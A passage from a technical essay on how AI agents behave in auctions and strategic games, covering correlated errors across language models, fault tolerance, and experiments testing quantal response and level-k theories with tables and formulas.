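Honest bidding in the licence auction resists coalitions but not faults. If B agreed to bid 0, A would pay 20 instead of 25, but B would gain nothing unless A paid it to do so. B's misreading alone costs A 15, so honest bidding is not even 1-immune.

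An agent that is confidently wrong counts as a traitor in this theory, even if it means well, because it keeps sending wrong messages. It would do less harm if it doubted itself and fell silent. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults*, prove that an agreement protocol that tolerates *s* traitors can instead tolerate *s* silent players and *s* self-interested players at the same time. Existing protocols designed only for silent players can tolerate just under half of the players being silent, but then cannot tolerate even one player who would profit from disagreement.

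In large games, faults may do little harm even if nobody has designed for them. Gradwohl and Kalai consider people who either stay home for a fixed payoff or go out for a payoff of 1 minus the share of others who are out. In the symmetric equilibrium, both choices are equally good. If 50 of 1,001 people behave arbitrarily, they change the payoff from going out by at most 50/1,000, or 0.05, so nobody else can gain more than that by changing plans.

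Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, proved general results of this kind. If no player can affect another's payoff much, the sound players' strategies in every Nash equilibrium remain nearly optimal despite a number of faults proportional to *n*. If players care only about how many others choose each action, not who chooses it, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number of faults proportional to √*n*. The first result doesn't cover an auction for one item, where a single bid can cost A 15 however many bidders there are. Both results show only that sound players have little reason to change their plans, and the outcome may still be bad for them.

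A large game can lose its stability if many players respond to the same signal. In another of Gradwohl and Kalai's examples, each person has a two-thirds chance of being someone who stays at home if tonight's television programme is good and goes out if it is bad. The others don't know how good the programme is, and want to go out only if fewer than half of the population does. Whatever they decide, they will regret it either if the programme is good or if it is bad, however large the population is, because about two thirds of people respond to the programme in the same way. A language model that ran two thirds of the agents in a market could have the same effect.

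### Ten agents on one model

Suppose that each of ten agents misreads a contract 10% of the time, and that the mechanism tolerates three faulty agents. If their errors are independent, the probability of four or more is

1 − Σ C(10, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(10 − *i*) ≈ 1.3%

where the sum runs over *i* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. If all ten run on one model and always err together, the probability is 10%, about eight times as high, although on average one agent errs in both cases. The failure is also harder to notice, because nobody dissents.

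Partial correlation can be as dangerous as perfect correlation. Suppose some contracts are more confusing than others, so the chance of misreading follows a beta distribution across contracts with a mean of 10%, and agents otherwise err independently. The probability that four or more of the ten agents err is then 5.8% if the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.1, 9.7% if it is 0.26, and 11.1% if it is 0.4. The last figure is slightly higher than the 10% for perfect copies because some contracts mislead four or five agents without misleading all ten.

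In an auction, however, an error shared by all the agents can do less damage than an error by one of them. If all three agents read nine years instead of five and scale up their values to match, they bid 72, 45 and 36. A pays 45 for a licence worth 40 to it and loses 5. The licence still goes to the right firm because the shared error leaves the ranking of the bids unchanged, whereas in a vote on the length of the licence, a shared error can change the result.

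### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models don't seem alike just because both are usually right. On Helm, which covered 71 models, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

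Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures. These models are now old, and random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone.

Newer results also suggest that models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations between models' forecasting errors that are several times the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, though the human figures come from earlier work and not from the same questions.

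A low correlation does not by itself make shared errors rare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both err 10% of the time and ρ is 0.36, they err together 4.2% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Halving both error rates instead, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.0%.

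Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

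Consistency checks find some shared errors without anyone needing to know the right answers. For example, a deployer could ask an agent whether the licence runs for more than five years, and separately whether it runs for five years or less. An agent that says yes to both must be wrong about one. But B's agent would say yes to the first and no to the second, as a sound agent would if the licence ran for nine years. Contradiction checks therefore miss agents that are consistently wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors to find false claims that two models had both accepted. The best detector scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims, where 0.5 is chance, but detectors scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets.

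### Repeated errors and random ones

Copies of one model don't always make the same mistake, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. If B's agent reads nine years all 30 times, its error is entirely bias, and every copy will share it. If it reads nine years three times and five years 27 times, its error is mostly variance, and ten copies will seldom all make it at once.

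Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, coding tasks and other problems. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. A deployer can therefore correct random misreadings with a few extra readings. If an agent misreads a contract one time in ten at random, the majority of three readings is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. Extra readings don't help if the agent misreads the contract every time, and they make the deployer more confident in the mistake.

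Hägele and colleagues also reported that in several settings larger models erred more randomly than smaller ones. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. If a model gives the right answer eight times out of nine, the original method attributes all of its error to variance and gives it the maximum score for randomness, 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, it scores 0.125. The score can therefore rise just because a model becomes more accurate. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures. On all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest on the hardest questions.

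This objection is serious for the claim about size but weaker for the finding about long reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, which should have lowered the score, but the score rose.

In their own test, Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions 20 times each. Each model took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions. They chose questions that were clear and had high stakes or obvious answers, so answers about a difficult contract might vary more. But if newer models are also this consistent when they are wrong, copies of the same model will share most of their mistakes.

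### What the remedies cost

A designer could require participants to use different models. The table shows the effect for ten agents and a limit of three faults, assuming that agents on the same model always err together and that each model errs 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Number of models | Agents on each model | Chance that more than three agents err |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
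| 2 | 5, 5 | 19% |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 1 each | 1.3% |

Adding a second model nearly doubles the risk, because a mistake by either model is enough to break the limit. Mixing models helps only when no model runs more agents than the mechanism can tolerate, which is three here. Even then, five models are worse than four, because more pairs can fail together.

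These figures overstate the benefit of the cap, because different models do not err independently. The extra models may also be less accurate. If the best model errs 10% of the time and the other three err 20% of the time, the four-model arrangement fails about 14% of the time, more often than the best model alone.

Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated hiring with models that had rated real résumés. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used recent models from different companies, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. These models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, but applicants then had the best chance of getting a job they preferred, because those who received offers tended to receive several.

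Firms' judgements still overlapped a good deal when each firm picked its model at random. With 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Independent random rankings would have left 0.3% without one. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable.

A cap is also hard to enforce, because a model's name may not reveal what it shares with others. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but found that the two models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A designer would have to test the models on the same questions instead of relying on what deployers declare.

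Counting all copies of a model as one participant avoids a false sense of security, but it may leave very few participants. Ten agents running on four models count as four participants, too few for Eliaz's mechanism to tolerate a single fault. Even different models may each need to count as less than one participant. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

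Merging copies makes sense when agents vote on a fact, such as the length of the licence. It does not work for bids, because A, B and C value the licence differently even if their agents all run on the same model.

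## Experiments in simple games: does quantal response fit AI play?

Researchers can test logit QRE's predictions in games small enough to solve by hand. The most useful prediction is that players make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. If AI agents behaved this way, a designer could rely on high stakes to prevent the worst errors. AI agents mostly haven't behaved this way in experiments so far, although people also violate some of the same predictions, and a few of the striking results came from faults in the experiments.

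### Matching pennies with a growing prize

Foster ran the cleanest test, on Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The models played a version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt had earlier tried on people. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, as multiples of a base prize.

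| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set the multiplier *k* to 2, 4 or 8. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every *k*, because only that mix keeps Column indifferent and Column's prizes don't change with *k*. Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*, which keeps Row indifferent.

For logit QRE with precision λ, let *p* be the probability of Top and *q* the probability of Left. Top is worth *kq* − 1 more than Bottom, and Left is worth 1 − 2*p* more than Right, so

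*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(*kq* − 1))) and *q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2*p*)))

At λ = 0, both players choose each action with probability 50%. As λ rises, Row plays Top more often to get the larger prize, but Column responds by playing Left less often, which makes Top less attractive again. The share of Top climbs to a peak and then falls back to 50%. If both players have the same λ, this share peaks at 67.5% for *k* = 4 and 84.7% for *k* = 8.

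In a cruder theory, Row assumes that Column plays each action with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is then (*k* + 1)/2 from Top and 1.5 from Bottom, so Row always plays Top when *k* is 4 or 8 and is indifferent when *k* is 2.

The table compares these predictions with the models' choices when they reasoned before answering. Each figure for Haiku, Luna and Gemini is based on 360 replies, and each figure for the other three models is based on 1,440.

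| | Top, *k* = 4 | Top, *k* = 8 | Left, *k* = 4 | Left, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Logit QRE, same λ for both | 50–67.5% | 50–84.7% | 25–50% | 12.5–50% |
| Best response to a coin-tosser | 100% | 100% | tie | tie |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
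| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

At *k* = 8, every model chose Top far more often than logit QRE allows. People did too, with 96% choosing Top in Goeree and Holt's experiment, so this failure of QRE is not specific to AI agents.

QRE can fit Luna's and Nemotron's play if Row and Column have different precisions, but a value fitted to one game does not carry over to the other. If Column hardly responded to payoffs, it would play Left about half the time, and a precise Row would then almost always choose Top. Luna's precision as Row has to fall from about 11 at *k* = 4 to about 4.3 at *k* = 8, and Nemotron's from about 4.0 to 1.3.

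Regular QRE does not fit the remaining models, at least if each model is paired with itself. In any regular QRE, Row can favour Top only if Top pays more, which requires Column to play Left more than 1/*k* of the time. As Column, Gemini never played Left at *k* = 4 or 8, so Top would earn the base prize and Bottom would earn twice as much. Yet as Row, Gemini chose Top 98.9% of the time at *k* = 8. Qwen3.8's play conflicts with regular QRE in the same way at both multipliers, as does that of Gemma 4 and Haiku at *k* = 4.

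The models knew only that they faced "another participant", so they had no reason to expect a copy of themselves, and Top may well have been the better choice against some other opponent. But Gemini's reasoning was inconsistent between roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the big prize, so it chose Right. Each choice is a sensible response to a belief, but the two beliefs can't both be true of the same population of players, so random noise in the choice of action describes this behavior poorly.

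### Averages that hide near-certain choices

At *k* = 2 the two actions are equally attractive, and every theory in the table predicts that Row will choose Top half the time. The models' averages were between 48.9% and 50.3%, as mixing would produce, but the models were not mixing.

Foster wrote twelve versions of each problem, varying the letters used for the actions and the order in which they were listed. As Row, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies, Nemotron in 1,438, and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Top was listed first in half of the versions, so the average rate of choosing it had to be near 50%.

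The same thing can happen when the payoffs are not tied. With a base prize of $100 and *k* = 4, Gemma 4 without reasoning chose Top every time it was listed first and never when it was listed second. Its average was 50.0%, exactly the Nash prediction. An analyst who saw only that average could conclude that Gemma 4 plays Row's equilibrium strategy, or that it chooses at random with λ = 0, but an opponent who saw the prompt could predict every move. Nemotron's 47% for Left in the table has a similar cause. As Column, it picked the first-listed action in 95.5% of replies even after reasoning.

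Once the payoffs seemed to favour one action, order affected the models that reasoned much less. At *k* = 4 and 8, Gemma 4 played Row in 72 versions of the problem across the three base prizes, and in 65 of them it chose Top in all 40 replies. The choices were still close to certain, but now for a reason connected with the prizes.

Near-certain choices also make copies of a model act alike. When two copies of the same model received the same prompt as Row, they made the same choice at least 90% of the time in every case except Gemini at *k* = 4, where they did so 57% of the time. Equilibrium play would give 50%. An analyst who treats the copies as independent draws with some λ will badly understate how often a hundred copies all make the same choice.

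Showing a model its past choices corrects how often it picks each option, but the choices remain predictable. In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six picked a given letter between 49% and 55% of the time. They did this by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would produce that split in only about 12 of 48.

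### Solving the game and then picking one side

Ignorance of game theory does not explain this. Foster read 68 replies from the games with *k* = 4 and 8, and found that all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 16 from Gemma 4 had calculated the equilibrium correctly. Most of the 20 Haiku replies had too, though two got Column's probability wrong and one left it unfinished. The models then picked one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would toss a coin in equilibrium, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

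The models often gave poor reasons for their final choice. In several Column replies, they chose Right because equilibrium puts more weight on it, treating "play Right seven times in eight" as "play Right". In others, they noticed that both actions would earn the same and chose Left because it gave the two players more money in total. Some of Gemini's replies named Goeree and Holt, and its reasoning summaries mention them in 42% of its Row replies at *k* = 4. At least that model had therefore seen the experiment before, and its choices may partly reflect what it had read about how people play.

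A player loses nothing by picking one action in a single round if the opponent is playing its equilibrium strategy, because both actions then have the same expected payoff. Picking one action leads to large losses when the opponent can predict the choice. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain over its equilibrium payoff by learning patterns from half of a model's replies and exploiting them in the other half. The gains ranged from 16% against Gemini to 56% against Nemotron.

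The models also have trouble randomizing when told to. In the task with stated probabilities, models that reasoned first nearly always chose the more likely letter. Qwen3.8 was told to pick a letter one time in three and picked it in none of 480 separate replies. The task has no payoffs, so it isolates this failure, which logit QRE cannot represent.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the letter task, all six models used it nearly every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about the error that exact randomising would produce in samples of that size. In the game, the tool helped only the models that used it.

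| Model | Used the tool at *k* = 4 and 8 | Top at *k* = 8, with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

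The gains against Haiku and Luna with the tool are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of its decisions at *k* = 2, where it treated the choice as a tie, but in only 7% at the higher multipliers, where it was confident of the answer. An optional tool is of little use to an agent that is sure it doesn't need it. Foster suggests that a deployer who knows the right probabilities should state them and supply the tool, instead of leaving both decisions to the model.

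Haiku's results are hard to reconcile with treating λ as a fixed property of a model. Without the tool, it chose Top more often than any shared λ allows. With the tool, it came close to Nash equilibrium in both roles, which logit QRE approaches only as λ goes to infinity. The model and payoffs were the same in both cases, and the only change was a paragraph offering a random number, which may also have worked as a hint to randomise.

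### What the response to stakes implies

When Foster raised the base prize tenfold, the models' choices barely changed, whereas quantal response with a fixed λ predicts a large shift. With a base prize of $10 and *k* = 8, the predicted share of Top is highest, at 84.7%, when λ is 0.123 per dollar. With the same λ, that share should fall to 58% at a base prize of $100 and to 51% at $1,000, because bigger prizes make both players more precise and push them towards Nash equilibrium.

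An analyst can remove the conflict by measuring every payoff relative to the base prize. But then the formula no longer implies that mistakes become rarer when more money is at risk, which is the property a designer wanted.

The prize amount affected play in a few cases, but without any trend. As Column at *k* = 8, Luna played Left 17.5% of the time with a base prize of $10, 32.5% with $100 and 19.2% with $1,000. Foster concludes that the amount affects choices the way letters and listing order do, not as an incentive.

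### Twelve more games and a correlated version

Results from one game might not hold in others. Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions by AI models in twelve laboratory games that Selten and Chmura had earlier run with people. They tested six OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the mini version of each), all older than the models Foster tested. The models answered with a single letter and were given no information about their opponent.

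The study measures misfit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect fit. The average misfit for logit QRE was 0.009 for pairs of people and 0.243 for pairs of AI models. Logit QRE therefore typically gave the outcomes of human play 99% of the probability that a perfect description would have given them, and the outcomes of AI play about 78%.

Part of that gap arises because the human figures average over many people who played 200 rounds and could learn from them, while each AI figure describes one pair of models making one-off decisions. Averaging can make a group of people with different fixed habits look like a single noisy player, which can't happen with a lone model that has one fixed habit. The difference is still large, and it fits what Foster found within each prompt.

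Zhao and colleagues hoped to do better by dropping the assumption that players err independently. They start from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody can gain by disobeying. Correlated QRE relaxes this condition by giving each recommendation a slack, which is a limit on the player's gain from disobeying it multiplied by how often the mediator makes it. The model predicts the pattern of play closest to uniform among those that stay within the slacks.

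In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, a player who follows a recommendation to cooperate gives up 1 each time, so a slack of 0.2 permits cooperation at most 20% of the time. In the pattern closest to uniform, each player cooperates exactly 20% of the time. With no slack, nobody cooperates, and with a slack of 0.5 or more, each player chooses between the two actions at random with equal probability.

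This cut the misfit by 57% for people, to 0.004, but by only 3% for AI pairs, to 0.235. The 3% comes entirely from one of the twelve games, and without that game ordinary logit QRE would fit the AI pairs slightly better on average.

This is a weak result for a model with four slacks to adjust in each game, when logit QRE has only one parameter, its precision. Zhao and colleagues also scored both models on the same data they had used to fit them, which favours the one with more parameters. The extra parameters help so little because the slacks can only make play more random, and nothing in the model can make a player favour the action with the lower payoff. There was also little correlation to find, because the AI players decided separately and without a shared signal, so only something in the layout of the prompts could have linked their decisions.

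The study also reports figures for people playing against AI models, but nobody played those games. Zhao and colleagues calculated the figures by multiplying the human frequencies by the AI ones. This makes the two sides independent by construction, so logit QRE's better fit there is expected.

Seven larger games had three to seven actions per player, and the correlated version had the lower average misfit in six of them. Two of those six comparisons cannot be right as printed. In a three-by-three game, the reported misfit of logit QRE is 10.6. But at λ = 0 the formula predicts all nine outcomes equally often, and the misfit of that prediction cannot exceed ln 9, about 2.2. In one of the five-by-five games, the reported misfit is 7.4, while the maximum at λ = 0 is 3.2. The fitting procedure must have missed better values of λ.

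Logit QRE clearly fit best in one kind of game. In that three-by-three game, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini put 98 to 99% of their play on the only pure Nash equilibrium, and a high λ describes this well. The formula can therefore fit near-certain play when the agents are certain of the right action.

### Depth and precision that the data cannot separate

A third approach models limited reasoning as well as noise. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues fitted a "truncated" QRE to 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 trials of each model in each game. As in the cognitive hierarchy model, players reason different numbers of steps, with an average of τ, but here they also make logit errors. A player who reasons *k* steps has precision γ*k*, so players who reason further also choose less randomly. The fit estimates τ and γ for each model in each game.

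OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned most deeply by this measure, though none of them scored highest in every game. o1 scored 4.7 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic prisoner's dilemma. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater depth. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 11,000 tokens on average in the competitive game, where its depth was close to zero, and about 1,800 in the basic cooperation game, where it tied for the highest score.

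Depth has no meaning when precision is zero, because every player then chooses at random, however many steps it has reasoned, and all values of τ give the same prediction. For the 16 main models, 79 of the 208 published precisions are zero to three decimal places. GLM-4 has a precision of zero in twelve of its thirteen games. Its estimated depths in those games still range from 0.17 to 1.49, so the differences between them did not come from the depth of its reasoning.

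High scores can also mislead. o1 scores 4.7 in the competitive game, but with a precision of 0.064. At that precision, if one action is worth 10 points more than another, a player who reasons one step would choose it less than twice as often. The claim that o1 thinks nearly five steps ahead therefore depends on the assumption that o1, and every player it imagines, chooses almost at random for the first few steps.

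In some games the question of depth does not arise. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is best for anyone who reasons at all, so one step leads to the same choice as ten. At the precision Jia and colleagues estimate for o1 and o3-mini there, which is about 5, players who reason at least one step practically always defect and the rest defect half the time. The share of defection is then close to

1 − e^(−τ) / 2

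so o1's depth of 0.14 is another way of writing that it defected about 57% of the time, and o3-mini's 3.35 that it did so about 98% of the time. o1 may have reasoned just as far and decided to cooperate.

When a model always chooses the action that reasoning players favour, the likelihood keeps rising as τ grows, so the estimate of τ depends on where the software stops. Nine of the 32 depths in the two games with uncertain payoffs are exactly 4.225, which looks very much like such a stopping point. The published precisions for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also seem to be swapped, judging by other models with identical depths. Jia and colleagues compared their fits with uniform random choice, an easy standard to beat.

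### When the parser plays the game

A harder test of the formula is whether it predicts choices better than a simple average does. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, applied this test after finding that much of their first release was wrong. They had run 1,855 games among seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

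In the main game, a bluffing contest, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Players can also challenge a claim. If the claim was a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. Otherwise, the challenger loses 2 and the accused player gains 2.

The first release limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Models that reason at length often reached the limit before writing anything visible, and the program that read the answers recorded a fixed default move instead. It recorded a claim of 1 for 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns and 86% of GPT-5 mini's. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded defection for 78% of Kimi K2's turns. Kimi K2 beat its cooperative opponents easily, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun credited it with well-timed strategic defection and a λ of 1.10. In an auction, the default was the equilibrium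 bid, so a model that gave no visible answer appeared to bid perfectly.

The first release also reported that bluffing converged on an equilibrium rate of 34%. The correct equilibrium rate for players with a number from 1 to 3 is two thirds, because they should always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. The apparent convergence came largely from empty answers, which the program counted as honest claims. Among valid answers, the bluffing rate moved between 48% and 64% over the ten rounds and did not settle.

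With the empty answers removed, λ in the bluffing game ranged from 0.53 for Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. These estimates still rely on the wrong payoffs, because the fitting code kept a formula from an early draft in which players earn the number they claim. In the prisoner's dilemma, λ was zero for every model with usable data. In logit QRE, that means choosing between the two actions at random, but the models cooperated in about 90% of valid answers. The fit gave zero because the payoffs it used favour defection, and logit QRE never predicts that players will choose the worse action more than half the time.

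Pechon-Elkins and Chun then compared these predictions with a simple average, giving each model one fixed probability of bluffing and using it to predict choices they had kept out of the fitting. The fixed rate did at least as well as every equilibrium and QRE candidate they tried. It uses no information about payoffs, whereas λ is meant to describe how choices respond to payoffs. If QRE can't predict better than a constant, there is little reason to trust λ for a game with different payoffs.

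Most of these models are old, and the faults came from one research team's software, but the same kind of fault can arise wherever a model reasons before it answers. Foster's first limit for Qwen3.8 was 16,384 tokens, and the model still ran out in 285 of 3,024 replies, nearly all of them in the games with unequal prizes. Foster doubled the limit and started again. If the program had filled in a move for those replies, the error would have been concentrated in the games that mattered most.

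### Temperature, order and wording

Even with clean data, the fitted λ depends on settings unrelated to the game as well as on the model's response to payoffs. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. A model chooses its next word with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the score it gives the word and *T* is the temperature. This is the logit formula with 1/*T* in place of λ. If the scores of two answer letters differ in proportion to their payoffs, doubling the temperature halves the fitted λ, although the model's evaluation of the payoffs is unchanged.

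In Foster's data, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 increased how often Qwen3.8's immediate answers departed from its usual choice for a given prompt, from 9% to 31% of replies. Gemma 4's share rose less, from 1.5% to 6.9%, even when the temperature went up to 1.5. The extra randomness pushed choices towards 50% whether or not that was the equilibrium. When a model reasons first, temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and its effect on the final choice is harder to predict. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried four temperatures with Haiku 4.5 and saw no clear pattern in its bluffing, but they played only ten games at each.

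The order of the options distorts λ in a different way. Gemma 4's immediate answers at *k* = 4 would imply a very large λ if Top were always listed first, and would be inconsistent with QRE if Top were always listed second. Averaging over both orders gives a moderate λ that doesn't describe the model's play in either order.

Wording can matter as much. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways without changing the payoffs. Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 or 59% of the time under all three. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time when the game was presented as a story about claims and bluffs, 67% as a formal description, and 65% as a bare list of payoffs. The versions also differed in how prominently they showed the range of permitted claims, so the story itself may not be the cause. In an auction or a market, the deployer chooses the prompt, temperature and tools, and the designer,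 who needs to know λ, sees none of them.

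## Experiments on depth of reasoning: does level-k fit AI play?

Level-k reasoning seems to describe AI agents better than random noise does. Under level-k, players choose with near certainty based on a false belief about their opponents, which is roughly what Foster's models did in matching pennies. Researchers have tested it mainly on the game it came from, guessing two-thirds of the average.

### Guessing against people

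In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to play against the kinds of people who had taken part in earlier experiments. Each model answered 50 times per scenario. Against undergraduates like Nagel's, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, with an overall mean of 15.6. Nagel's undergraduates had averaged 36.7.

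The best guess was 24.5, two-thirds of the students' average of 36.7, and all five models guessed too low. A guess of 2.8 makes sense only if everyone else averages about 4.2, so the models overrated the students. This is a confident error about other players, because the guess is sensible given a false belief about them. As with other level-k mistakes, a bigger prize would not correct it, and copies of the model would tend to share it.

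The prompts may have encouraged the models to overrate their opponents, though. They told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so a model that reasoned from its own ability would have assumed the students had that ability too. The models also didn't always overrate people. First-year economics students had averaged 29.3 in another experiment, which makes the winning number about 19.5. Four of the five models guessed higher than that, so they underrated this group.

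Guesses depended heavily on how the prompt described the opponents. Alekseenko and colleagues described them as people with high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. They also reworded the game against Nagel's undergraduates, once with synonyms and once as a television game show in which contestants put stones into a pot. The table gives average guesses, all with a target of two-thirds.

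| Model | High-scoring opponents | Low-scoring opponents | Undergraduates, synonyms | Undergraduates, game show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 30.4 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.4 | 23.9 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5 | 23.1 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

Every model guessed higher against weaker opponents, as a good player should. But GPT-4o mini guessed too high against the undergraduates under both rewordings, and Llama 4 Maverick dropped to 0 when the rewording replaced numbers with stones. Fitting a level to each column would therefore give a different level from one column to the next.

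People make the same kind of mistake about AI models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player version for £3, once against other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students' choices averaged 29 against people and 23 against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0 against the models. These students cited the models' reasoning ability or, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate. Both models had picked 50. Overestimating them didn't lose the students any money, because any number below 50 beats two players who both pick 50.

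### Separating beliefs from responses

A guess of 10 could come from a player who expects others to average 15 and responds correctly, or from one who expects 30 and gets the arithmetic wrong. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) distinguished these cases by telling eight models how deeply their opponent reasoned, then checking whether each model chose the best response.

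The researchers used the guessing game and two others. In the money request game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. The third game was a six-by-six table of payoffs with no story, which the models could not have encountered in textbooks. Most models could respond correctly to opponents who reasoned fairly deeply, and reasoning models did so more reliably than the rest. Many failures in the guessing game were arithmetic errors. When the researchers accepted answers within 10% of the right number instead of 5%, scores often rose noticeably.

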